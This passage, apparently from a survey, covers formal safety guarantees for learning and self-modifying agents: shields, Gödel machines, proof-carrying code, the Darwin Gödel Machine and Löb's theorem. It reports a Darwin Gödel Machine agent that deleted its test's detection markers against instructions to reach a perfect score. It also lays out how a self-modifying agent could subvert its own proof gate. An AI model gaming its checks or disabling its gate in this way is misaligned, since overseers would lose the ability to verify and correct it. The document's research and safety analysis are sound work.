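This argument doesn't depend on the learner, which can be of almost any kind. Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it corrects unsafe choices. The second arrangement works even for an agent that has finished training. But the shield has to stay on after training, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the actions the shield kept correcting.

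They tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the video game Seaquest. Where they report a time, computing a shield took about two seconds or less. The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of the simulation, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen and didn't affect the learner's performance. The learner saw only the screen, but the shield read depth, oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A robot would have to estimate these from its sensors, and the proof would then depend on the estimates being right.

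The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the designers' model allows. If the environment does something the model rules out, the agent wins the game by definition, and the shield's guarantee no longer applies from then on. A coarser model is easier to get right but makes the shield block more harmless actions. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, but only relative to the model. Fulton and Platzer's "justified speculative control" (2018) is a related approach that combines a proof about control with learning.

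Banerjee and colleagues object that run-time methods are "limited to observed traces" and cannot guarantee safety on unseen inputs. That is fair to a monitor that only checks for violations as they happen, but less fair to a shield computed from a game, whose proof is finished before the agent acts and covers every run that the model allows. Banerjee and colleagues' own guarantee also works by testing outputs at run time and replacing the bad ones.

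A monitor that computes its predictions while the agent waits may answer too late. *Keeping Intelligence under Control* (Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi, 2018), a proposal without experiments, gives the example of a car planning to cross an intersection within two seconds. The light may turn red before the monitor has worked out that crossing is safe. A precomputed shield only looks up its answer, but the proof still needs an assumption about how quickly the answer arrives.

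### Restricting the learning rule

Designers can also prove that learning never produces dangerous parameters, which makes a run-time check unnecessary. Suppose the cart stored fractions in its table and rounded them to whole numbers when it moved, and that it learned by the rule

new entry = (1 − α) · old entry + α · target,

where α is the learning rate and the target is the step that its latest experience favours. If α is between 0 and 1, and the old entry and the target are both at most 2, then

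new entry ≤ (1 − α) · 2 + α · 2 = 2.

The limit on the entries is an inductive invariant of learning, and the rest of the cart's proof still holds. But the proof now depends on the learning rate. With α = 1.5, an old entry of −2 and a target of 2 would give a new entry of −0.5 · (−2) + 1.5 · 2 = 4.

Unlike a wrapper or a shield, this approach doesn't interfere with the agent's actions, but each new learning rule needs a new proof. It also works best for learners as simple as the cart, because limiting one of the cart's table entries limits one action, while a limit on a neural network's weights may reveal little about its outputs.

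### Proving only that the agent acts correctly on its beliefs

The cart's proof assumes that the stored position is the cart's real position. Without that assumption, the proof shows only that the cart never takes a step that would lead into cell 10 if the stored position were correct. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues have worked on proofs of this type, which show that an agent acts correctly given what it believes.

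Such a proof can cover all histories because percepts influence the agent's choice only through its beliefs. A self-driving car might receive any of a vast number of camera images, but its decision-making module may only need to know whether there is a pedestrian ahead. The verifier can then check both cases without modeling the camera. If the agent later does harm, the theorem also narrows the search for the cause, since the decision module cannot have chosen an action it believed to be harmful.

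The theorem does not cover whether the agent's beliefs are true. If the cart's stored position got stuck at 3, the cart could drive into the drop without violating the theorem. The theorem also does not require the agent to find out what it doesn't know, so an agent that never looks for pedestrians would easily satisfy it. This is a large omission for a learning agent, because the learned part is often what turns percepts into beliefs.

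### Claims that cover less than all histories

Some tools check every run, but only up to a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. A cart with no cap needs five steps of +2 to get from cell 0 to the drop, so it would pass a check of all runs of up to four steps. Learning makes the horizon harder to choose, because dangerous behaviour may appear only after a long period of experience.

When chance is involved, it may be impossible to guarantee that an agent never reaches an unsafe state, so designers have to limit the probability instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that automatically generates a model of a small grid world for PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. In one world the agent walks on slippery ground near lava. The tool computes the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching the lava, and its shields use a threshold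 on this risk. In another world an adversary chases the agent, and the shield is designed for the adversary's worst possible moves instead of assigning probabilities to them.

Even if the risk of each action stays below a threshold, the risk over a whole run can be large. If each step carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million steps is about 63%. A claim about all histories avoids this problem because, if every step is certain to preserve the invariant, there is no risk to add up.

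Learning theory can instead show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule learned from random samples errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same source. The rule may still make some errors, and the bound itself may occasionally fail. The bound also assumes that future inputs resemble the samples, but an agent's own behaviour can change the inputs it receives. For example, if a cart trains mostly on cells 0 to 5 and then learns to drive further, the samples contain little information about the cells where a mistake would be fatal.

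Tests on unseen cases have similar limits. In the airline task, Banerjee and colleagues had 38 customer interactions left for testing. An agent that broke a policy in 7% of interactions would still complete all 38 without a violation about one time in sixteen. Their proof is the reason to expect a lower violation rate from their agent.

### When choosing new code is an action

All of these methods leave the agent's code fixed. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, bring code changes into the history itself. In their model, the agent's action at step t is a pair,

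aₜ = (ăₜ, pₜ₊₁).

The first part is what the agent does in the world, and the second is the name of the policy that will choose the next action. A function ι turns each name into a policy. For example, a name could be the text of a program, and ι could be an interpreter for that programming language. To keep its current policy, an agent names that policy again. Some policies have no name, because a policy is a function on histories that contain names, and there are more such functions than names.

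Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a policy maps whole histories to actions. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps updating its estimates of how good each action is, therefore follows one policy throughout, and so does the cart with its changing table.

Everitt and colleagues ask whether an agent that could modify itself in any way, at any time, would do so in harmful ways. Their agents choose actions to maximize expected utility. A utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and uses its current utility function to evaluate the future.

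Their example for utility functions is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The replacement would look perfect if the agent judged the future by the new function, but it looks bad by the current one because the agent would stop trying to win. An agent that fails to anticipate its modifications makes a different mistake. It predicts its future as if its current policy would stay in force, so every possible successor looks equally good, and it may pick a terrible one.

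The agents in this result are perfect optimisers. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined what happens when an agent's first choice may fall short of the best by up to ε in expected utility. Let γ, a number below 1, be the factor by which utility shrinks in the agent's eyes with each step of delay. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1. The agent tolerates it if γᵗ⁻¹δ ≤ ε, so the expected loss at step t can be as large as

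δ = ε / γᵗ⁻¹,

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ), at which the agent has lost everything there was to gain.

The tolerated loss grows exponentially with time. With γ = 0.99, the most an agent can gain is 100. If ε is 0.01, a ten-thousandth of that, the bound reaches total loss after a little over 900 steps. With γ = 0.9 and the same relative error, it takes fewer than 90. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this bound in a world with one percept and two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The agent can behave perfectly for a long time and then hand over to a successor that always takes the worthless action, because the loss is too distant to matter when judged from the first step.

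They stress that this deterioration is a worst case. Errors in an agent's knowledge are also less dangerous than errors in its optimisation. An agent that optimises perfectly but whose utility function is off by up to ε at each step loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs, because it never chooses a successor that looks worse by its own standards.

Neither paper proves a safety property. "Harmless" here means that the agent's expected utility does not fall, so catastrophes could still happen rarely, or even often if the utility function doesn't penalise them. Both papers also concern what an agent would choose to do, whereas a safety proof can rely on what the rest of the program allows the agent to do.

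### What has to stay unchanged

The model of Everitt and colleagues suggests a way to cover every successor with a single proof. If programs are just names in a history, then code is a kind of data, and the only real program is the interpreter. The interpreter never changes, so the proof would only need to be about the interpreter.

The cart shows why this fails without something more. Suppose its program is stored as text, which an interpreter runs at each step and which the program itself may overwrite. The condition "position at most 9" is no longer inductive. It permits a state with the cart at cell 9 and the stored text "position = position + 1", and from there one step leads into the drop. The invariant has to grow to "position at most 9, and the stored program belongs to S", where S is a set of programs. For every program in S, one step from any position up to 9, on any percept, must

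1. leave the position at most 9, and
2. leave a program in memory that also belongs to S.

If the interpreter runs any text and lets it do anything, proving the interpreter correct establishes neither condition, because both then depend on the individual program.

The designers can meet the first condition by moving the cap out of the text and into the interpreter. If only the interpreter can change the position, and it always applies the cap, every program satisfies the condition. S can then be the set of all programs, which makes the second condition trivial. The cap now shields against the agent's successors, and one proof covers them all, including badly written and hostile ones.

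A fixed gate can meet the second condition by storing a new program only after establishing that it belongs to S. This allows more freedom than a fixed cap, since a successor may control the cart's movement in an entirely new way, but each change needs a check. The condition is also met if the original program never rewrites itself, in which case S has one member and the unchanging part is the whole program.

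Whichever part stays fixed has to be out of the agent's reach in the world as well as in the code. The formal model treats modifications as separate from actions in the world. Everitt and colleagues mention a robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that damages its computer by running into a rock. For agents like these, an ordinary movement can change the code. The environment model behind a shield must then include the computer that runs the shield, and the winning region must exclude states from which the agent could tamper with that computer.

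A fixed gate can also become an obstacle, because an agent that improves in every other respect must still submit its changes to the original checker. If the agent may replace the gate too, the second condition can no longer rely on a fixed checker. The current program must then establish, before handing over control, that its successor will be just as strict about the program that follows it.

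## How would an agent that changes itself only on proof work?

For each change, part of the agent would propose a new program, together with a proof that the program meets the specification. The gate would check the proof, and the agent would hand control to the new program only if the proof was valid. If the design works, checking one proof per change keeps the agent safe through any number of changes.

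### The induction over generations

Call the original program P₀, its successor P₁, and so on. A program counts as safe here if it never breaks the specification while it is in control. The argument that every generation is safe works like the cart's proof, with code changes in place of steps. It has three premises:

1. P₀ is safe and has a sound gate.
2. If Pₙ has a sound gate, then Pₙ₊₁ is safe.
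3. If Pₙ has a sound gate, then Pₙ₊₁ has a sound gate too.

P₀ has a sound gate, so P₁ is safe and has a sound gate. The same then holds for P₂ and every later program.

If P₀ is unsafe, the agent may do harm before it changes any code. For example, if the designers had started the cart's cap at cell 9 instead of cell 8, a step of +2 from cell 8 would lead into the drop. A flaw in P₀'s gate can stay hidden for much longer. A proof checker with one faulty inference rule might accept a thousand good successors before it receives a proof that exploits the fault. An automated search is quite likely to find such a proof eventually, because it tries anything that the checker might accept.

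The second premise fails if the gate relies on a false assumption. For example, if the gate assumes that no table entry exceeds +2 but the learner can write +3, the gate can accept an unsafe successor even though its proof is valid.

The handover itself can also fail. Suppose the cart is at cell 8 and switches to a program that stores its distance from the drop instead of its position. If the switch leaves the old number in memory, the new program reads 8 as a distance and acts as if the cart were at cell 2. It takes an uncapped step of +2, which puts the cart in cell 10, the drop. Both programs have valid proofs, but the new program's proof holds only if the stored distance is correct when it starts. The gate therefore also needs a proof that the handover puts the new program in a state that satisfies its invariant.

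### When an edit alters the gate

The third premise is the hardest to secure. Suppose the cart's gate demands a proof that the new program's own movement code never takes the cart into cell 10. The cart submits two edits:

1. Replace the gate with one that accepts everything. The movement code stays the same, so the old proof still works, and the gate accepts the edit.
2. Raise the largest step to +3. The new gate accepts this without a proof.

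The cart can now drive into the drop, even though the only proof a gate checked was valid. The theorem covered the successor's own actions but not which programs it later accepts. The proposal that Sotala and Yampolskiy describe therefore includes a second proof, that the changed version still follows the rule of proving before modifying.

Less obvious edits can have the same effect. The agent might add a false axiom, reword the specification, or set a time limit after which the gate accepts edits by default. It might also leave the gate unchanged and add a routine elsewhere that overwrites code without calling the gate.

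A fixed gate, permanently out of the agent's reach, would rule all of this out. A more flexible rule lets the agent replace the gate if it can prove that, for every program Q and every proof q,

new gate accepts (Q, q) ⇒ old gate accepts (Q, q).

The new gate is then at least as strict as the old one, so it is sound if the old one is. The agent can install a faster checker this way without proving that either gate is sound. However, no later generation can accept anything the original gate would have rejected, so the agent can never benefit from stronger axioms. To install a gate that accepts more, the agent has to establish that the new gate's proofs are trustworthy. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this, as the next section explains.

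### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed an agent that may rewrite any part of its software, including the part that looks for proofs, so it has no fixed gate. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 work used formulas that refer to themselves.

The initial software has two main parts, which run side by side. The solver deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning program. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the software and a proof that the rewrite is worth making. It reasons from axioms that describe:

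- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's state;
- the initial software, including the searcher (a program can contain its own description, just as a program can print its own text);
- whatever the designers know about the environment, perhaps only as probabilities;
- rewards, costs and the utility function u, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

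The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher gives short turns to many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each of them builds a proof line by line. It can add a line only by quoting an axiom, applying an inference rule to earlier lines, or recording what part of the machine's memory currently contains. Invalid lines cannot get in, so checking the finished proof is trivial.
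2. The proof technique also writes a candidate program, called *switchprog*, that would carry out the rewrite.
3. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem, which has the form

   u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t).

4. If it is, and time t has not yet passed, the machine waits until t and hands control to *switchprog*, which may overwrite all of the software.

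The theorem names a time because finding and checking a proof takes time, and the machine's state changes meanwhile.

Some target theorems should be easy to prove. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime to make, the searcher can prove that it is worthwhile without calculating the utility of either option. The machine ignores improvements that it cannot prove worthwhile from its axioms. Some such improvements exist because, as Gödel showed, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

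If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching and can still adopt any better rewrite it might find later. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal, although the new program need not be the best possible one, and a machine that never finds a proof never improves. His theorem also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't contradict each other. Consistent axioms can still be false, for example if the real hardware differs from its description, and a proved improvement may then make things worse.

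The searcher is optimal in a similarly limited sense. It divides its time among proof techniques according to the probability it assigns to each, and its running time exceeds that of the best technique by at most a constant factor. But if there are ten possible instructions at each step, a 50-instruction technique has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, and the constant can be as large as 10⁵⁰. Schmidhuber points out that the machine can remove such slowdowns by rewriting its searcher. But it would first have to use the slow searcher to find a proof that justifies the rewrite.

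The machine deals with the third premise through its target theorem, which covers the machine's whole remaining life and therefore every later rewrite that the present one makes possible. Schmidhuber gives this answer to readers who ask what stops later changes from being destructive. The successor doesn't have to keep a gate. For example, if the machine could earn the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, it might delete its proof searcher to save time, which would be correct by its own standard.

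If a successor will keep rewriting itself, any proof about it has to cover programs that nobody has written yet. The natural way to do that is to argue that the successor will make only changes it has proved to be good, so the machine again has to trust its successor's proofs.

### Why higher expected utility is not the same as safety

The target theorem is that a switch raises expected utility, which can be true even if the switch is unsafe. Suppose the cart loses 1,000 points if it enters the drop. A new program would earn 20 points more than the current one but add a 1% chance of entering the drop. Its expected gain is 20 − 0.01 · 1,000 = 10 points, so the target theorem is true and a Gödel machine that proved it would switch.

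A larger penalty helps but does not solve the problem. Let the total reward lie between 0 and R, let M be the penalty for entering the drop, and suppose that the switch raises the probability of entering it from p to p′. The target theorem requires the gain in expected reward to be greater than M(p′ − p). That gain can be at most R, so

p′ − p < R / M.

With R = 100 and M = 1,000,000, a single switch could still add a risk of almost one in ten thousand.

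The theorem also shows only that the successor is better than the current program. If the current program enters the drop in half of its runs, a successor that enters it in a third may well count as an improvement, even though both would violate a safety property that forbids entering the drop.

The design allows other utility functions, including ones based on worst-case performance. The designers could score a program 1 if no run that the axioms allow breaks the specification, and 0 otherwise. A safe program could then never adopt an unsafe successor, because that would lower its score. But proving that a successor scores 1 means proving that it is safe for every history. This is the task the earlier sections described, and the Gödel machine doesn't make it easier.

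An agent that changes itself only on proof protects the utility function its designers give it. It can replace that function only if it proves that the change is better according to the current one. Similarly, the chess agent described by Everitt and colleagues has no reason to adopt a function that always returns 1. If the designers forgot to penalise some kind of harm, the same rule preserves that mistake.

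### Attempts to build one

Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA later worked on implementing the design, and *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) presented part of this work. Bas Steunebrink described its progress in a MIRI interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). He had built a system called Sleight, in which running programs can inspect and change their own code and each other's. Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and can interrupt a program between any two of them, which gives about 50 million chances per second to inspect the program on an ordinary desktop computer. A program can cripple itself, but it cannot crash the virtual machine that runs it.

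Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved. He was still working on how to describe the system's operation within a program that the system itself runs, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also wanted to see how well existing theorem provers would work. Automated reasoning usually assumes that its subject does not change, whereas a Gödel machine's prover has to reason about a running program that contains the prover. He was not optimistic that one could simply start such a machine and wait. He thought people might have to spend a lot of time interacting with it, testing it and correcting it to keep its growth stable.

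According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible Gödel machine remained out of reach until powerful language-model agents arrived. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the best-known system of that type, accepts changes to itself without proofs.

Others hoped to preserve an agent's goals with less than a full proof. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) proposes an architecture that designers could wrap around many different AGI systems, in which a powerful but narrow AI component that estimates probabilities plays an important role. Goertzel argues informally that GOLEM may be able to keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence. The stated aim is a system that is "probably beneficial" and "almost surely not destructive", and an informal argument that relies on estimates can't support a stronger conclusion. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or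 Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) considers systems that should be able to upgrade their software and hardware in ways earlier versions would not have foreseen, while preserving critical invariants. As its title indicates, the goals themselves may also evolve, if their evolution is moderated.

### Letting someone else find the proof

A Gödel machine has to find its own proofs, which is the expensive part. Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s, gives that job to whoever supplies the program. It lets a computer run code from a stranger without trusting the stranger:

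1. The user of the code sets a policy, for example that the code may read and write only certain parts of memory.
2. When code arrives, a tool on the user's side works out a formula from the code and the policy. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
3. The producer of the code supplies a proof of this formula.
4. A small checker on the user's side verifies the proof. If the proof is valid, the code can run with no further monitoring.

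If somebody tampers with the code before it reaches the user, the tool will usually produce a different formula, which the old proof doesn't prove. If the proof is still valid, the altered code also obeys the policy.

Adam Chlipala, a former student of Necula's, explains in *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* why this division of labour makes sense. A programmer understands a program better than its users do, and each step of a proof follows a fixed set of rules, so the proof is easy to check even if it was very hard to find. He contrasts proofs with digital signatures, which only show who sent a program. A new maintainer took over event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, and added malicious code that became active only in certain circumstances involving bitcoin. A signature would not have exposed the code, because it really did come from the package's maintainer.

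In a self-modifying agent, the part that writes successors is the producer, and the gate is the user's side. The trusted base therefore includes the policy, the tool that generates the formula, and the checker, but not the part that writes successors.

Most of the original work on proof-carrying code dealt with memory safety, the guarantee that code uses only the memory it is permitted to use. This guarantee would stop a successor from overwriting a gate stored outside that memory, but not from driving the cart into the drop. The designers could therefore use an easy, well-understood kind of proof to support the third premise and a more specialised proof for the cart's movements.

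Researchers have also verified real programs that rewrite themselves. Most verification methods assume that a program's code stays fixed while it runs. Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg dropped this assumption in *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007). Their logic treats the instructions in memory as ordinary data, so a proof can describe the code stored at an address just as it can describe a number stored there. They proved the logic sound in the proof assistant Coq and used it to verify machine-code programs that generate or alter their own instructions. They also verified a boot loader, which copies an operating system into memory and starts it.

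Self-modification alone therefore does not prevent proof. But people wrote these proofs before the programs ran, for rewrites they had planned themselves. None of the programs generates its own rewrites, so none has to check whether a rewrite is safe.

### Proof as the acceptance test in a search

CryptOpt (2023), by Joel Kuepper, Chlipala and colleagues, uses an automated search to generate fast machine code for cryptography, and accepts or rejects the programs it finds. It builds on Fiat Cryptography, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output computes the right mathematical functions. All major web browsers use Fiat Cryptography for parts of their security code, but its output originally had to go through an ordinary C compiler, and the result was much slower than experts' best handwritten code.

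CryptOpt makes small random changes to a program, such as reordering its instructions, runs each version on the actual processor and keeps the fastest. A separate checker then verifies that this version computes the same function as the original program. The checker is meant to catch errors caused by bugs in the search, which should only make changes that preserve behaviour. The checker has its own machine-checked proof, so nobody needs to trust the search. Its designers built it to suit the search, so for this narrow class of programs it should be complete, meaning that it never rejects a correct program, as well as sound. CryptOpt has set speed records for some algorithms on particular processors.

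Chlipala regards this as a general recipe. A proof covers every situation and a computer can check it almost instantly, whereas natural selection may take an animal's whole lifetime to evaluate it, and only in the situations it meets. A language model could propose the changes in place of CryptOpt's random search, and its unreliability would not matter because the checker would reject its mistakes. Chlipala did not know of anyone who had tried this with CryptOpt. He admits that scaling up the tools and deciding what to prove about a powerful agent are both very challenging, but is optimistic that both can be done.

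CryptOpt avoids the second of these difficulties because its specification only requires new code to compute the same function as before. That is enough when the only goal is speed, but an agent that wants to make better decisions has to behave differently from its predecessor, so its specification must say which differences are acceptable. The third premise holds automatically for CryptOpt because its search never edits itself or the checker. CryptOpt is good evidence that a proof-based gate can work alongside an untrusted search, but it provides no evidence about what happens when the search can change the gate.

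### Replacing the proof with a benchmark

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the idea of an agent that rewrites its own code but replaced proofs with tests. They argue that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice that a change to an AI system will help. For example, giving a coding agent a new testing tool seems like an obvious improvement, but a tool designed for a different setup may confuse the agent.

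Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model stays fixed, and only the program around it changes. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent examines logs of its own performance, proposes a new feature and adds the feature to its own code.
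3. The system tests the resulting agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An 80-round run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, took about two weeks. The other benchmark, Polyglot, has tasks in several programming languages. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | Original agent | Best agent found |
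|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench, with a newer language model substituted | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the agents made real improvements and did not merely adapt to one model or one set of tasks. Among other things, the agents had learned to edit single lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best one.

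No proof-based system has produced comparable results, but the tests guarantee much less than a proof would. They cover only a sample of tasks and measure only success at programming. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify undesirable behaviour over the generations. The archive also admits agents that score worse than their parents. This was useful, since the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two such agents, but an unsafe ancestor could do damage before its descendants improve on it. The experiment relied on isolated environments, time limits and human monitoring for protection.

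In a further experiment, an agent defeated its own test. The language model sometimes wrote out fake commands and results instead of running anything, and the researchers wanted the agents to fix this. The agent's code added special markers to the records of real commands. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the test counted this as a faked command. One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the test could no longer detect fakes. The best honest solution scored 1.67. The researchers had hidden the test functions from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the functions were visible.

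A proof would not necessarily have prevented this. If the specification had been "no marker ever appears in the model's text", the cheating agent would have met it, and its change would have been accepted with a valid proof. Nothing protected the code the test depended on. A contract stating that this code must not change would have blocked the edit.

A safety gate only needs a proof that a change does not break the specification. Zhang and colleagues' objection to requiring proof, that nobody can prove a change to be *beneficial*, does not apply here. An agent could prove that its new version never writes to files outside its own folder, and use benchmarks to test whether that version is better at programming. CryptOpt similarly proves correctness and measures speed.

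The Darwin Gödel Machine is more conservative than Schmidhuber's design in one respect. A fixed procedure, which the agents cannot edit, selects parents and maintains the archive. Zhang and colleagues leave changing this to future work, though they also suggest exploring an unmodifiable component that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent go further and allow edits to the modification procedure itself. If the gate can change and there is no proof about the new one, there is no longer any reason to believe the third premise.

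The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The newer system guides its search with a measure defined on clades, where a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. The measure is meant to approximate the Gödel machine's ideal of judging a change by everything that follows from it. But the Gödel machine needs a proof that covers its whole future, whereas this measure can include only descendants that the system has already produced and tested.

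## Can an agent trust the proofs of a successor as strong as itself?

An agent that may replace its own gate has to judge a successor before the successor has proved anything, so it cannot check the successor's proofs one by one. It would have to show in advance that whatever the successor proves is true, but a theorem of mathematical logic rules this out if the successor's axioms are as strong as its own.

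### An agent that acts only on proof

Logicians usually study the problem with a suggester–verifier agent. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, describe it as a program with two parts. The suggester is sophisticated code that nobody has to trust. It returns a command and a proof that the command is no worse than some default. The verifier is short, simple code that checks the proof:

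```
(command, proof) = suggester(observation, default)
if verifier accepts (observation, default, command, proof):  do command
else:  do default
```

For the cart, the default could be to stand still, and the suggester could be a neural network that writes proofs. Standing still is safe, so we can read "no worse than the default" as "safe".

Building a successor is one of the commands the suggester may propose. Suppose the successor has the same design but a better suggester. The agent cannot work out what the better suggester will propose (if it could, it would hardly need the successor). Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called this problem Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had noted how hard it is to write a character cleverer than oneself. An agent can reason about a more powerful reasoner only abstractly, from general facts about its design. The useful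 fact here is that the successor never departs from the default without a valid proof, which suggests the following argument:

the successor does *a* ⇒ there is a proof that *a* is safe ⇒ *a* is safe.

The agent can prove the first implication by analysing the verifier's code. The second is the difficult one.

### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

Let T be the theory in which the agent reasons, meaning its axioms and rules of inference. T must include ordinary arithmetic, and a program must be able to list its axioms. "T ⊢ φ" means that T proves φ. Proofs are finite texts, which one can encode as numbers, so T can also express the statement "T proves φ". We write this statement as □φ. T is consistent if it does not prove 0 = 1, so its consistency is the statement

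Con(T) = ¬□(0 = 1).

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T). Gödel constructed a sentence G that T proves equivalent to ¬□G, "T does not prove G". If T proved G, it would also prove □G, because the proof of G can be checked in T. But □G contradicts G, so a consistent T does not prove G. This argument can be formalized in T, which gives T ⊢ Con(T) → G. If T also proved Con(T), it would therefore prove G and be inconsistent.

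Löb's theorem (1955) extends Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to other sentences: if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. It follows from Gödel's theorem in five steps.

1. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ.
2. Let T′ be T with ¬φ as an extra axiom. From ¬φ and line 1, T′ proves ¬□φ, "T does not prove φ".
3. If T′ were inconsistent, then assuming ¬φ in T would lead to a contradiction, and T would prove φ. So "T does not prove φ" implies that T′ is consistent, and T′ proves its own consistency.
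4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ is inconsistent.
5. Assuming ¬φ in T therefore leads to a contradiction, so T proves φ.

The soundness schema for T consists of the statements □φ → φ for every sentence φ. Together they express that whatever T proves is true. A consistent T cannot prove the whole schema, because the instance for 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T). By Löb's theorem, T can prove an instance only if it already proves φ.

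Now let S(a) stand for "action *a* is safe", and let the successor also reason in T. The obstacle takes four lines:

1. The agent can prove: if the successor does *a*, then □S(a).
2. It needs: if the successor does *a*, then S(a).
3. To get from line 1 to line 2 by general trust in the successor's proofs, it needs □S(a) → S(a) for every action *a* that the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □S(a) → S(a) only for the actions that T already proves safe.

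The cart shows why line 4 is so restrictive. Let *a* be an uncapped step to the right from cell 9, which T can prove is unsafe. To rule out that the successor will take *a* because of a proof that it is safe, the agent would have to prove that T contains no such proof. But an inconsistent T would prove everything, including that *a* is safe, so the agent would be proving that T is consistent, which it cannot do. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. A successor with stronger axioms is no easier to trust, since anyone who trusts all of its proofs also trusts all of T's.

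Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the obstacle. For one statement and one fixed limit of k symbols, T can in principle check every text of that length. But with 100 symbols to choose from, there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 50 symbols, so a practical agent would want one short argument that covers all limits. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a bounded version of Löb's theorem, due to Andrew Critch, that applies to such arguments. Here □ₖφ means "T has a proof of φ within limit k". If T proves □ₖφ(k) → φ(k) for all k above some number, then T proves φ(k) within limit k for every sufficiently large k. As with the original theorem, T can justify general trust in proofs of φ only where it can prove φ anyway.

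The theorem can also be useful to agents. The same paper considers DupocBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, within its limit, that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays a copy of itself, the copy cooperates only if the same search succeeds. By the bounded theorem, both find a proof and cooperate if the limit is large enough, although one might expect two such cautious programs to defect. Each proves a specific fact about its opponent's behaviour, without needing to trust the opponent's reasoning in general.

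### A chain of weaker theories

A theory can prove the soundness of a weaker one. Start with a theory T₀, let T₁ be T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀, and continue in the same way. Then

T₁₀₀ ⊢ □₉₉φ → φ, T₉₉ ⊢ □₉₈φ → φ, and so on,

where □₉₉ means "T₉₉ proves". An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉. Kumar and Fallenstein list this "descending trust" as a partial solution.

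Each successor has weaker axioms than its predecessor, even though successors are meant to be improvements. The chain is also finite, so after 100 handovers the agent reasons in T₀ and can no longer approve a successor this way. A longer chain only postpones this. An agent that starts at level one million and modifies itself once a second would use up its levels in less than twelve days.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for ways around this problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Its announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes "tiling" agents as those whose decision systems approve building highly similar agents with similar goals, creating a repeating pattern.

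One of their constructions is a chain of theories that never ends. Let ψ(n) state that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Each theory Tₙ in this chain consists of ordinary arithmetic plus the statements

ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ).

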